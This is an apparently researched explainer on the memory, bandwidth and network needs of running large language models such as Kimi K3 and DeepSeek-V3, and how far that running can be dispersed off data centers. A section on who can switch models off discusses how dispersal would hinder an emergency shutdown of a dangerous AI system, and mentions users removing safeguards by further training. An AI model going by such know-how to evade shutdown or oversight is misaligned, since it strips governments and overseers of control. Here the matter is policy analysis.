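# The Hardware Needed to Run a Frontier AI Model, and How Widely It Can Be Dispersed

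## What a large model needs in order to run

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and its quality depends mostly on its weights, also called parameters. These are numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them, sometimes trillions. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep the weights of their leading models to themselves and sell access over the internet, which makes those models closed. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download and run on their own machines.

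Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes the first and most compute-intensive stage of training a model. Each chip processes a batch of text, adjusts the model's weights slightly to fit that batch better, shares the change with all the other chips, and repeats the process billions of times. Inference, or serving, uses the trained model to produce output without changing its weights.

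### Memory, and why it matters more than arithmetic

Both jobs run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). When a model writes text, the chip is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can read from memory in a second, rather than by arithmetic, because it has to fetch weights before it can multiply anything by them. Bandwidth has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold and their bandwidth grew 17-fold, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

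Data-center accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. In Ma and Patterson's ballpark figures, one recent stack holds 48 gigabytes and delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second. An ordinary DDR5 memory module holds 64 gigabytes but delivers only 51 gigabytes a second, and a flash card holds 4,096 gigabytes but delivers only 4 gigabytes a second. Reading 48 gigabytes once would take about 0.03 seconds from the HBM stack, 1 second from the DDR5 module and 12 seconds from the flash card. Cheaper memory can hold a large model, but the user has to wait longer for its output.

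The wait matters because a model generates its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on all the earlier ones. During this stage, called decode, a chip serving a single user must read the weights again for every token, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of chip designs, describes its arithmetic units as sitting idle meanwhile. The chip does much more arithmetic per reading in the earlier stage, called prefill, because the model can process the whole prompt at once.

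For each new token, the chip must read the KV cache ("key-value cache") as well as the weights. The cache stores a record of the text so far, so the chip doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens. It grows with the length of the text, and every user's conversation needs its own. For long texts, the cache can match or exceed the weights in size, according to the same survey.

Many of the largest models now use a design called mixture of experts. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) describes it as many small "expert" networks in place of one big block, with a router that selects only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an extreme case. Its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. The router picks 16 of 896 experts. The chips read and multiply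 under 4% of the weights per token, but the next token may need different experts, so all 2.8 trillion have to be stored within reach. At 4 bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes. Mixture of experts therefore reduces arithmetic and reading, but not the memory a model fills. Ma and Patterson count it among the trends that make inference harder, since developers use the reduced computation to build bigger models.

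Two techniques reduce the memory a model needs. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, and distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Moonshot ships K3 already quantized, and Meta distilled its 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer from the larger Muse Spark 1.2. Glimmer runs in 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, on a laptop or a single consumer GPU, according to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*. A model shrunk to fit on a laptop may no longer have the capabilities that caused concern, and how much ability it keeps has to be measured.

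### Four needs

People who disagree about whether a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) can run on ordinary computers often mean different things by "run". At least four needs hide in the word:

1. to hold one working copy, a complete set of weights loaded on hardware and able to answer;
2. to run that copy fast enough for useful work;
3. to serve millions of users, or to run many copies at once;
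4. to go on training the model.

The hardware needs enough memory to hold a copy of the model, and Ma and Patterson say that this capacity determines the minimum hardware. The memory can be spread across several nodes (a node is one machine, or one group of closely connected machines). In an arrangement called pipeline parallelism, engineers divide the model's layers among the nodes, and each node passes its intermediate results to the next. Slow memory also counts toward the total. Of the four needs, memory capacity looks the easiest to meet outside a data center.

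Speed is harder, because it depends on both bandwidth and the delay between chips. Ma and Patterson write that data center inference used to run on a single chip, but large weights now require several, which constantly exchange small messages. For such messages, delay matters more than how much data the link can carry. If the chips are in different cities, the delay recurs with every token. The speed required depends on the work. Someone waiting at a screen wants a reply in seconds, while an overnight job can run slowly. Reasoning models need more speed because they write a long run of "thought" tokens before the answer begins.

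Each request a model serves needs memory for the KV cache, in addition to the memory that holds the weights. A model of 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes about 14 gigabytes, so it may load on a GPU with 16, according to Modular's *Calculating GPU memory for serving LLMs*, a software vendor's handbook. One short request may then work, but longer prompts or a few more users soon use up the remaining memory. Large installations can also batch requests, so that one reading of the weights yields the next token for many users together, and each chip produces far more text than it would working for one person. This is part of why Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more accelerators for K3, a figure recorded in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, though that number is not the minimum K3 needs to run. Millions of people could in principle each keep a private copy without a data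 center, but together they would need vastly more hardware than if they shared large installations.

Training has usually needed the tightest connections between chips. A common method is data parallelism, in which each node holds the whole model, works on different data and shares its updates with the rest. In a conventional run, the chips share updates several times a second. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the power demand of the largest runs at the time well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use. They also describe newer algorithms that cut the communication between copies, often by a factor of as much as 500, which makes training over ordinary internet connections conceivable. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers apply after the first stage, needs fewer exchanges between chips even without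 these algorithms, so it may be easier to disperse. A copy that nobody can train further still works, but it stays the same while other models improve.

Some of these needs may be easier to disperse than others, and dispersing one shows little about whether the others can be dispersed. A hobbyist who got K3 to write one sentence an hour from a flash drive would show that an individual can hold a copy, but not that the model could be served to a whole country that way.

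### Who can switch it off

If a capable model runs only in a few large data centers, whoever controls them can stop it, ration it or inspect what people do with it. All of that becomes hard once the model runs on scattered machines controlled by many different people. How far have such machines replaced large data centers for running capable models, or how soon might they?

A recent case shows how central control works in practice. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order came in a letter that a US official confirmed was from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos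 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1 with added safeguards.

A letter to one company was enough to do this, because that company controlled access to the models. Nobody had to find a data center. No single company controls access to an open-weight model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stresses in a July 2026 post for Anthropic that released weights cannot be withdrawn and that their use is hard to monitor. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, adds that users can bypass built-in safeguards, for instance by training the model a little further. Once the weights are released, hardware is the main thing left to control, so it matters how much hardware a copy needs and who owns that hardware. K3 has made this pressing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported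 that K3 came close to the leading US models at a fraction of the cost.

Dispersal makes a dangerous AI system harder to shut down. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider how governments might do so in an emergency. They judge the task relatively straightforward technically if the system is confined to data centers. If it has spread across personal computers, they are unsure it can be done at all, and the methods they list for further research include cutting parts of the electrical grid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even if a shutdown succeeds, other people and systems may already have acted on what the system produced.

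Kryś and colleagues dispute that releasing weights amounts to spreading the capability. They argue that running a model at scale still takes specialised hardware, which is mostly in central clusters and costs more than most actors can pay. In their view, this leaves governments a point at which to intervene. The argument depends on the model being run at scale, so it covers the third need well. But someone who wants help with a single cyberattack may need only one copy running at a tolerable speed, which makes the cost of serving millions irrelevant to them.

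Other people fear the very existence of an off switch. In July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter defending open weights, reproduced in full in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 companies backing it by early August, and quotes its warning that a few closed models create "single points of failure" and leave critical technology with a few providers. Hindustan Times' editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* warns of a dependency that allows one government to turn off another country's capability overnight, a concern that is hard to dismiss after the June order. Three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI that US enterprises use in production through programming interfaces, according to World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose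 writer works for Reflection, which builds open-weight models. There are commercial interests throughout the debate, since Nvidia sells more chips if everyone runs models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

Some people have both fears. Barnett and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt AI, list the concentration of power among the dangers a halt should address. Both sides need the same facts about hardware, even if they hope for opposite answers.

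Dispersal also has two senses that are easily confused. Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates it across distant sites, and "decentralised" when many contributors supply the machines and no central body coordinates them. A company that spreads its work over five of its own data centers still controls all the hardware, so the work is distributed but not decentralised. The same distinction applies to inference.

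### Kinds of evidence

A model's published size and a chip's specifications can be used to calculate the minimum memory needed to hold a copy of the model and the maximum speed at which a given bandwidth lets a user receive text. Real systems do worse than these limits, sometimes by a lot. Operators' reports show what hardware companies actually use, but a company serving millions of users chooses hardware that lowers the cost of each token, and this may be far more hardware than the model needs in order to run.

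Controlled experiments compare a model before and after quantization, or a distilled model with the one it learned from, to measure how much performance is lost. Their results hold for the models and tests the researchers chose, and outsiders cannot run these experiments on models with closed weights. Demonstrations, in which somebody gets a huge model to answer on one computer or trains one over the internet, show that this is possible. They are much weaker evidence that it is practical, since people seldom publicise failed attempts.

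Hardware counts estimate how many accelerators exist and who has them. Analysts often convert different chips into H100-equivalents, which measure computing power relative to one Nvidia H100. This measure covers only arithmetic, counted in FLOP (single operations on decimal numbers), so a chip can rate highly and still lack the memory for a large model. Forecasts and policy analyses, including arguments that computing power is the best point of control, can describe what would follow if the hardware spread, but their conclusions are no more reliable than the measurements they start from.

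## Calculating the memory and speed of one working copy

Anyone who knows a model's size can work out how much memory one copy needs. The weights usually take up most of it:

weight memory in bytes = total parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Seventy billion parameters take 140 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits each and 35 GB at 4 bits each. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts all the parameters, not just the active ones.

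Kimi K3 is a good example because Moonshot has published most of the numbers. At exactly 4 bits per weight, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes (TB), but the files Moonshot released in July 2026 are larger. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put them at 1.56 TB, and *Kimi K3 from day zero*, a post by Umans, a company that hosts the model, gives about the same total across 96 files.

The extra 160 GB probably comes from weights that stay at 16 bits, including two shared experts that process every token. Moonshot's model card on Hugging Face describes the weights as MXFP4, a 4-bit format, but Nvidia's deployment guide for K3 mentions that format only for the routed experts, the 896 from which the router chooses.

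The dimensions on the card make it possible to check this:

- An expert consists of three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million weights. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers (the remaining layer has none), the experts hold 2.72 trillion weights.
- MXFP4 adds an 8-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 weights, so each weight really costs 4.25 bits. The experts therefore take 1.45 TB.
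- The technical report puts K3's exact total at 2.78 trillion, according to genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. That leaves about 57 billion weights outside the experts, which take 0.11 TB at 16 bits.

The sum is 1.56 TB, which matches the size of the real files, so the vendors' figure is right and the 4-bit label is only approximately true. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators has 1,536 GB of memory, as Umans points out, so K3 at its real size is about 24 GB too large to fit. A 1.4 TB model would have fit with 136 GB to spare.

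### The cache for each conversation

The KV cache comes on top of the weights. In a standard design, every layer stores two lists of numbers for each token, a "key" and a "value", and it does so for each of several attention heads, which are units that look back over the text in parallel. Hence the formula:

cache per token in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The head dimension is the length of each list. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, and it normally stores each number in 2 bytes. The product is 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes per token. A conversation of 128,000 tokens therefore needs 42 GB of cache. Four conversations of that length would need 168 GB, which is more than the model's 140 GB of weights.

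Llama's design already reduces the size of the cache. The model has 64 attention heads, and each group of eight shares one set of keys and values. If each head had its own set, the cache for a single long conversation would take 336 GB.

The Chinese company DeepSeek went further with multi-head latent attention (MLA). For each token, a layer stores one compressed list, from which the model can recover the keys and values for all its heads. This list has 576 numbers in DeepSeek-V3, while a layer of Llama 3 70B stores 2,048. Per layer, that is a saving of 3.6 times over Llama's grouped design, and the saving is far larger over a design with no sharing. Across DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, at 2 bytes per number, the lists take up about 70 kilobytes per token, or 9 GB for 128,000 tokens. *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide to an earlier Moonshot model from the computing centre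 Discoverer, puts the saving at roughly 10 times, but gives the baseline as the uncompressed design in one place and the grouped design in another.

K3 uses MLA in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a summary that stays the same size however long the text becomes. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes the summary as a grid of 128 by 128 numbers for each head. If each of the 96 heads listed on the model card has one, the 69 layers together need 0.2 GB per conversation at 2 bytes per number, or 0.4 GB at 4 bytes.

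The card omits the length of the compressed list for the 24 layers whose cache grows. If it matches DeepSeek's 576 numbers, K3 adds about 28 kilobytes per token, and a conversation at its maximum length of 1,048,576 tokens needs 29 GB. The Llama design would need 344 GB for the same text. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a widely used open-source program for serving models, supports the assumption of 576. It states that one layer's fixed summary takes as much memory as the MLA cache for "a few thousand tokens", and with lists of 576 numbers it would equal the cache for about 2,700 tokens.

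K3 is typical in keeping a full record of earlier text in only about a quarter of its layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds about the same median share among its seven 2026 models. The cache is still shrinking, and much faster than the models themselves. In October 2026 Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a successor whose weights it planned to release by November 4, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. vLLM supports storing its cache in 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. But Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as another model of the 3-trillion class, so its weights are unlikely to be much smaller than K3's.

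### How many accelerators hold K3

Dividing 1,560 GB by the memory of one chip gives the smallest number of chips that can hold the weights. A B300 has 288 GB (vLLM, 2026), and an H200 has 141 GB. Real installations use more than the minimum, partly because servers usually come with eight chips.

| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Fewest chips that hold the weights | Memory left over | Chips in a published set-up | Memory left over |
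|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 40 GB | 32 | 1,000 GB |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 132 GB | 16 | 696 GB |
| B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 168 GB | 16 | 1,512 GB |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 168 GB | 8 | 744 GB |

The H100 set-up comes from Spheron, a company that rents out accelerators. The two-server H200 set-up comes from vLLM's deployment recipe, and the B200 and B300 numbers are the minimums in vLLM's guide.

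On paper, eight B300s can hold K3 with a third of their memory free, but vLLM's guide describes the model as one that "can barely fit" in such a server, partly because of how engineers divide the work. To get the fastest answers, they split every layer across all eight chips, which is called tensor parallelism. With MLA, all the heads use the same compressed list, so each chip normally needs its own copy of the cache. vLLM's sample command also limits the program to 90% of each chip's memory, or 259 GB. Each chip's share of the weights takes 195 GB, which leaves 64 GB for the cache and the program's working space. That is enough for at most two conversations of a million tokens at 2 bytes per number, or four at 1 byte. The server can therefore serve only a handful of people with very long texts, unless the engineers also divide the cache among the chips, which vLLM has begun to support.

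None of this is a problem for someone who wants a single private copy. One user with one conversation needs about 1.6 TB in total. The type of memory greatly affects the model's speed, but not whether it fits.

### The speed limit for one user

Because every token for a lone user requires a fresh reading of the active weights, memory bandwidth sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

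The chip reads about 137 GB of K3's weights for each token. The 16 chosen experts in each of 92 layers contain 49 billion weights, which take 26 GB at 4.25 bits each. The remaining 56 billion or so, more than half of K3's 104 billion active parameters, take 111 GB at 16 bits and are used for every token. The total is two and a half times the 55 GB that the active parameters would take if they were all stored at 4.25 bits. vLLM's description of its software is consistent with this estimate, since it includes special code for 16-bit arithmetic in several of K3's layers.

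The table below gives both versions of the ceiling. An ordinary PC reads its memory at roughly 100 GB a second, and a high-end workstation at about 800. A B300 is rated at about 8,000 GB a second, so eight of them reading at once reach about 64,000.

| Hardware | Bandwidth | Ceiling if every weight took 4.25 bits (55 GB) | Ceiling for K3 as released (137 GB) | Time to write 10,000 tokens as released |
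|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 100 GB/s | 1.8 tokens/s | 0.7 tokens/s | 3.8 hours |
| Workstation | 800 GB/s | 15 tokens/s | 5.8 tokens/s | 29 minutes |
| Eight B300s | 64,000 GB/s | 1,160 tokens/s | 467 tokens/s | 21 seconds |

Ten thousand tokens is not unusually many for K3, which always reasons before it answers. The workstation is slow but usable. On the PC, a hard question submitted before lunch would be answered by late afternoon, which is good enough for some purposes.

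Both rows overstate the speed of the smaller machines because they assume that all 1,560 GB fits in memory of that speed. Hardly any PC or workstation has that much. If the rest has to come from a flash drive, the drive limits the speed. A PC might keep the 111 GB that every token needs in its ordinary memory and read the 26 GB of chosen experts from flash at 4 GB a second, the rough speed that Ma and Patterson give for a flash card. Each token would then take about 7.6 seconds, and 10,000 tokens would take 21 hours. Keeping frequently used experts in memory would reduce these times somewhat.

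Several machines can together hold a model that is too large for one. In pipeline parallelism, four workstations could each hold a quarter of the layers. This solves the memory problem but doesn't increase the speed for a single user, because the machines read their quarters one after another, and the total reading time per token is the same as if one workstation held everything. In tensor parallelism, all the machines read at the same time, so their bandwidths add together, but they have to exchange results within every layer.

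The ceiling also applies only to writing the answer. Reading the user's prompt takes about two arithmetic operations per active weight for each token. For K3, a prompt of 10,000 tokens requires about 2 × 10^15 operations, which would take three and a half minutes on a processor that performs 10 trillion a second. A programmer who gives the model a large body of code would wait a long time before the first word appeared.

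Real systems run much slower than their bandwidth allows. vLLM's team measured K3 on GB300s, which are B300s combined with Nvidia's central processors. For a single user, eight chips produced 111 tokens a second, about a quarter of the theoretical maximum of 467. Sixteen chips, with twice the bandwidth, produced only 118.

The second result shows that reading takes up only a small part of the time per token. Eight chips need about 2 milliseconds to read 137 GB, but each token took 9. Sixteen chips need only 1 millisecond, but each token still took 8.5. The rest of the time goes to exchanging results between chips, starting thousands of small calculations, and preparing data for them. Some of this is software overhead that programmers can remove. For example, vLLM's team rewrote a bookkeeping step that no formula based on memory and bandwidth would have predicted. The rewrite cut the step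 from 870 microseconds to 34 and reduced the total delay by 6% in the configuration they were testing.

Speculative decoding can raise speed above the ceiling itself. A small "draft" model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, so each correct guess saves a full pass. With a draft model built for K3, vLLM's figure for eight chips rose from 111 to 331 tokens a second. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. K3 gained about 4.7 tokens per pass on coding and similar tasks, and 2.6 on creative writing.

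A machine with slow memory would gain less from this than the server did. Checking eight tokens at once means reading more experts, since each token uses its own set of 16. If these sets are independent, eight tokens use about 120 different experts per layer, and the data read per pass rises from 137 GB to 305 GB. On a PC limited by memory bandwidth, the coding rate would roughly double and creative writing would speed up by less than a fifth, before accounting for the time spent running the draft model.

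### Why sharing makes tokens cheap

Batching spreads each reading of the weights over many users, which is the main reason a data center can produce text much more cheaply than a machine that serves only its owner. In a model without experts, serving 64 users at once cuts the weight reading per token by a factor of 64.

Mixture of experts weakens the effect at first because different users need different experts, the same reason that it weakens speculative decoding. If we again assume that tokens choose their experts independently, the expected number of experts in use per layer for K3 is 896 × (1 − (1 − 16/896)^users). The table uses that formula and the sizes above. It leaves out reading each user's cache, which adds to the load when conversations are long.

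| Users served at once | Experts in use per layer | Read per pass | Read per token | Ceiling per user on eight B300s | Ceiling for all users together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 137 GB | 137 GB | 467 tokens/s | 467 tokens/s |
| 8 | 120 | 305 GB | 38 GB | 210 tokens/s | 1,700 tokens/s |
| 64 | 613 | 1,100 GB | 17 GB | 58 tokens/s | 3,700 tokens/s |
| 512 | 896 | 1,560 GB | 3 GB | 41 tokens/s | 21,000 tokens/s |

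With a few dozen users, the server already reads most of the model on every pass. Beyond that point, extra users add almost no reading, so doubling their number nearly halves the reading per token. At 512 users, each token requires about a forty-fifth of the reading that a lone user's token does. A very sparse model like K3 therefore needs many simultaneous users before it can be served efficiently, which favours large installations even more than an ordinary model would. These users also need memory. For 512 users, the fixed summaries alone would take between 100 and 220 GB, and the growing caches would add to that.

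A lone user who rents the hardware pays roughly three to nine times Moonshot's price per output token. On November 12, 2026, Spheron offered eight B300s for a total of $53.92 an hour, at a "spot" rate, which usually means the company can take the machines back at short notice. At vLLM's 111 tokens a second, a lone user gets about 400,000 tokens in that hour, or $135 per million. Speculative decoding lowers this to $45. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis, and that price has to cover its other costs. The comparison is rough because Moonshot bills input tokens separately. The lone user's figures also assume that the server is busy for the whole hour, since idle time is billed at the same rate.

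To bring the cost down to $15 per million tokens, the rented server would have to generate about 1,000 tokens a second, the output of nine such users. vLLM's guide claims over 2,000 "TPGS" for its high-throughput settings but doesn't define the unit. If it means tokens per GPU per second, eight GPUs would generate over 16,000 tokens a second, and the rent would be less than a dollar per million tokens.

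Someone with a PC pays no rent but is still limited by bandwidth. At 0.7 tokens a second, generating a million tokens takes 16 days of continuous running. If the machine draws 200 watts, that uses about 76 kilowatt-hours, which costs $11 at 15 cents each. The electricity alone therefore costs close to what Moonshot charges, and the hardware is extra. Running a private copy of a model this large is a poor way to save money, so people who do it will mostly have other reasons, such as privacy or wanting to do something that the company hosting the model would refuse or report.

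### Distance, and the models nobody outside can measure

All of these ceilings exclude the delay between machines, whose effect depends on how the engineers divide the model. According to vLLM's guide, the straightforward way to split K3's layers needs two exchanges per layer, or 186 per token. If each layer were split between machines in different cities and each exchange took 10 milliseconds, the exchanges alone would take almost 2 seconds per token, which is too slow for anyone who wants a quick answer.

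A pipeline slows down much less. With four workstations in four cities, results travel between machines four times per token, counting the return to the start, which adds 40 milliseconds at the same delay. Reading from memory already takes 171 milliseconds, so the speed drops from 5.8 tokens a second to 4.7. By this calculation, slow machines lose little speed by being far apart, because their memory limits them more than the network does. Fast accelerators would lose most of their advantage. But the calculation assumes a steady connection and four machines that never fail or leave, and only a trial can show how often volunteers' computers meet those conditions.

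The formulas need a parameter count, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish one for their flagship models, so outsiders have to estimate it from speeds and prices. One careful attempt is Ege Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for the research institute Epoch AI in December 2024. He put OpenAI's GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion, and warned that he could easily be off by a factor of two. Developers occasionally disclose a number themselves, as when Elon Musk said in November 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. In K3's 4-bit format, models of these sizes would take from about 106 GB to 3.2 TB, so the smallest would fit on one B300 and the largest would need 12. These figures are weak evidence about today's best models, because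 they describe models that have since been surpassed or, in Grok 5's case, one that was only planned.

The backward method gives only a loose estimate, as K3 shows. Suppose K3 were closed and an outsider knew only that eight B300s were generating 111 tokens a second for one user. Dividing 64,000 GB a second by 111 gives 577 GB read per token, over four times the true figure. Using the speed with speculative decoding gives 193 GB, which is closer, but only because two errors partly cancel. Even a perfect estimate of the active parameters would not reveal the total, which determines how much memory a copy needs, because the ratio of total to active parameters varies between models. The ratio is 27 for K3, 33 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro (1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active, according to genaiassembling), and exactly one for a model without experts.

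In Moonshot's own tests, K3 scored close to the best closed models of July 2026 on many tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 92.6. K3 trailed on other tasks, such as the professional ones in GDPval. If those scores hold up, K3's level of ability needs at most 1.56 TB of memory for the weights, however large the closed models are. Newer closed models have since moved ahead, and nobody outside the companies can say whether they need more.

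## What operators report about serving large models

Companies that sell access to models rarely disclose how much hardware they use. The most detailed account comes from DeepSeek, which described 24 hours of traffic to its V3 and R1 models in early 2025. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) calls the disclosure an "exceedingly rare look under the hood of an AI firm". V3 and R1 share a design with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. At 8 bits per weight, a copy takes about 671 GB. Newer models have surpassed both, but operators still serve large mixture-of-experts models in much the same way.

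### One day of traffic

DeepSeek's service for V3 and R1 ran on an average of 226.75 nodes and a peak of 278, according to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an English version of DeepSeek's post. Each node is a server with eight Nvidia H800s, so the average was 1,814 accelerators and the peak 2,224. For comparison, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. At night, when fewer people used the service, DeepSeek moved some of the nodes to research and training.

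Over the 24 hours, the models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, at 20 to 22 tokens per second per answer. This implies about 93,000 answers in progress at any moment, or 51 per accelerator.

Because prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the answer) strain different parts of a chip, DeepSeek runs them on separate groups of servers. The prefill servers send each finished KV cache to the decode servers. DeepSeek already had the cache on disk from earlier requests for 56% of the input tokens, so it could skip most of the prefill work for them.

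Each prefill node processed 73,700 input tokens a second, including cached tokens, and each decode node generated 14,800 output tokens a second. The English version of the post gives these rates for "each H800", but Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives them for each eight-chip node, and the daily totals confirm the per-node figure. At these rates, processing 608 billion input tokens in a day takes about 95 nodes and generating 168 billion output tokens takes about 131, for a total of about 227, almost exactly DeepSeek's average. Generating output therefore took more hardware than processing input, even though there were 3.6 input tokens for each output token.

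All these numbers come from DeepSeek, which also chose the day. Its headline claim, a profit of 545% over costs, assumes that every token sold at R1's full price, and the company itself cautioned that its real revenue was "substantially lower", as ThePrint's *China’s DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day* reported. The hardware figures have better support, because other engineers have built similar systems and got similar results:

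- The team behind SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, used 12 nodes of eight H100s. Each node wrote 22,300 tokens a second after prompts of 2,000 tokens, according to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025).
- vLLM reports 2,200 tokens a second per H200 in tests that imitate production, or 17,600 for eight.
- Ant Group served R1 on H20s, which have only 15% of the H800's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A node still wrote 5,700 tokens a second, as LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) records. That is 39% of DeepSeek's rate, which is what one would expect if arithmetic is not the main limit on decode.

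These results make DeepSeek's numbers believable, but they can't be used to rank the systems because the prompts differed in length. Closed laboratories publish few such results, and their services could need several times more or less hardware per user.

### Spreading the experts

Nine H800s have enough memory for V3's weights, but DeepSeek grouped its decode servers into units of 144 H800s. Most of V3's layers have 256 experts, from which a router picks eight for each token, plus a shared expert that processes every token. In each of these layers, every H800 in the unit held two of the 256 experts and a copy of the shared one, an arrangement engineers call expert parallelism.

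Spreading the experts across many accelerators shortens each step, because each accelerator has only a few experts to read. The whole unit also works on one large pool of requests, about 12,700 answers at DeepSeek's rates, so each expert processes many tokens each time its weights are read. A prefill unit was smaller, with 32 accelerators that each held nine of the experts and the shared one.

With two places on each of the 144 accelerators, there are 288 places for 256 experts, which leaves 32 spare. DeepSeek fills these with duplicates of the busiest experts, because an overloaded accelerator makes all the others wait. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company collects load statistics and adjusts the duplicates periodically, for example every ten minutes. This is easy enough for a company that controls all the machines, but it would be much harder with volunteers'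 computers that join and leave unpredictably.

The price of expert parallelism is constant communication. The router chooses again at every layer and for every token, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains, so each token's data has to travel to the accelerators with the right experts and the results have to travel back. Zhao and colleagues calculate how long this takes if each accelerator handles 32 tokens at a time:

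1. A token is a list of about 7,000 numbers. It goes to nine experts, at 1 byte per number on the way out and 2 on the way back. For 32 tokens, this comes to 6 megabytes per layer.
2. InfiniBand, the network between DeepSeek's servers, carries 50 GB a second to each accelerator, so the exchange takes 121 microseconds.
3. The system alternates between two batches, computing on one while it sends the other. In the best case communication is the only thing that takes time, and a layer takes 242 microseconds.
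4. With 61 layers, each token takes 14.8 milliseconds, which allows at most 67 tokens a second for each user.

DeepSeek's real service ran at about a third of this ceiling. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 accelerators with links of 900 GB a second, would raise the ceiling to about 1,200 tokens a second, though Zhao and colleagues stress that they have not tested this. A home internet connection of one gigabit a second has a four-hundredth of InfiniBand's capacity, so by the same calculation each token would take about 6 seconds, before adding the delay over long distances. Expert parallelism on this scale only makes sense inside a data center, and scattered machines would have to divide the model in some other way, such as a pipeline.

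Splitting prefill from decode puts much less load on the network, because the cache moves only once per request. V3's cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, so 5,000 tokens take 0.35 GB, which the same home connection could send in about 3 seconds.

Regulators have already tried to restrict links between chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with its connections inside the server cut from 900 to 400 GB a second, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to regulatory compliance. DeepSeek made up for some of the loss with eight network cards per server, and designed V3 so that a token's experts are on no more than four servers during training. The slower links required extra engineering, but DeepSeek still trained V3 and served it to the public.

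### Recommended sizes and smallest sizes

Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on a supernode of 64 or more accelerators, joined by links so fast that the group works almost like one machine. According to Hyperstack, a cloud company, Moonshot recommends this because efficiency improves when more accelerators share fast links. Northflank, another hosting company, notes that Moonshot has not published a minimum.

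Spreading the experts over more chips is more efficient because each chip has less to read at each step. K3's experts take up 1,450 GB, as calculated earlier. On eight B300s, each chip holds 181 GB and needs 23 milliseconds to read it at each step, if there are enough users to keep every expert in use. On 64 chips, each chip's share falls to 23 GB and the reading time to 3 milliseconds. The smaller share also leaves more memory for users' caches. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes how engineers setting up the model on H20s started by shrinking its weights to free memory for these caches.

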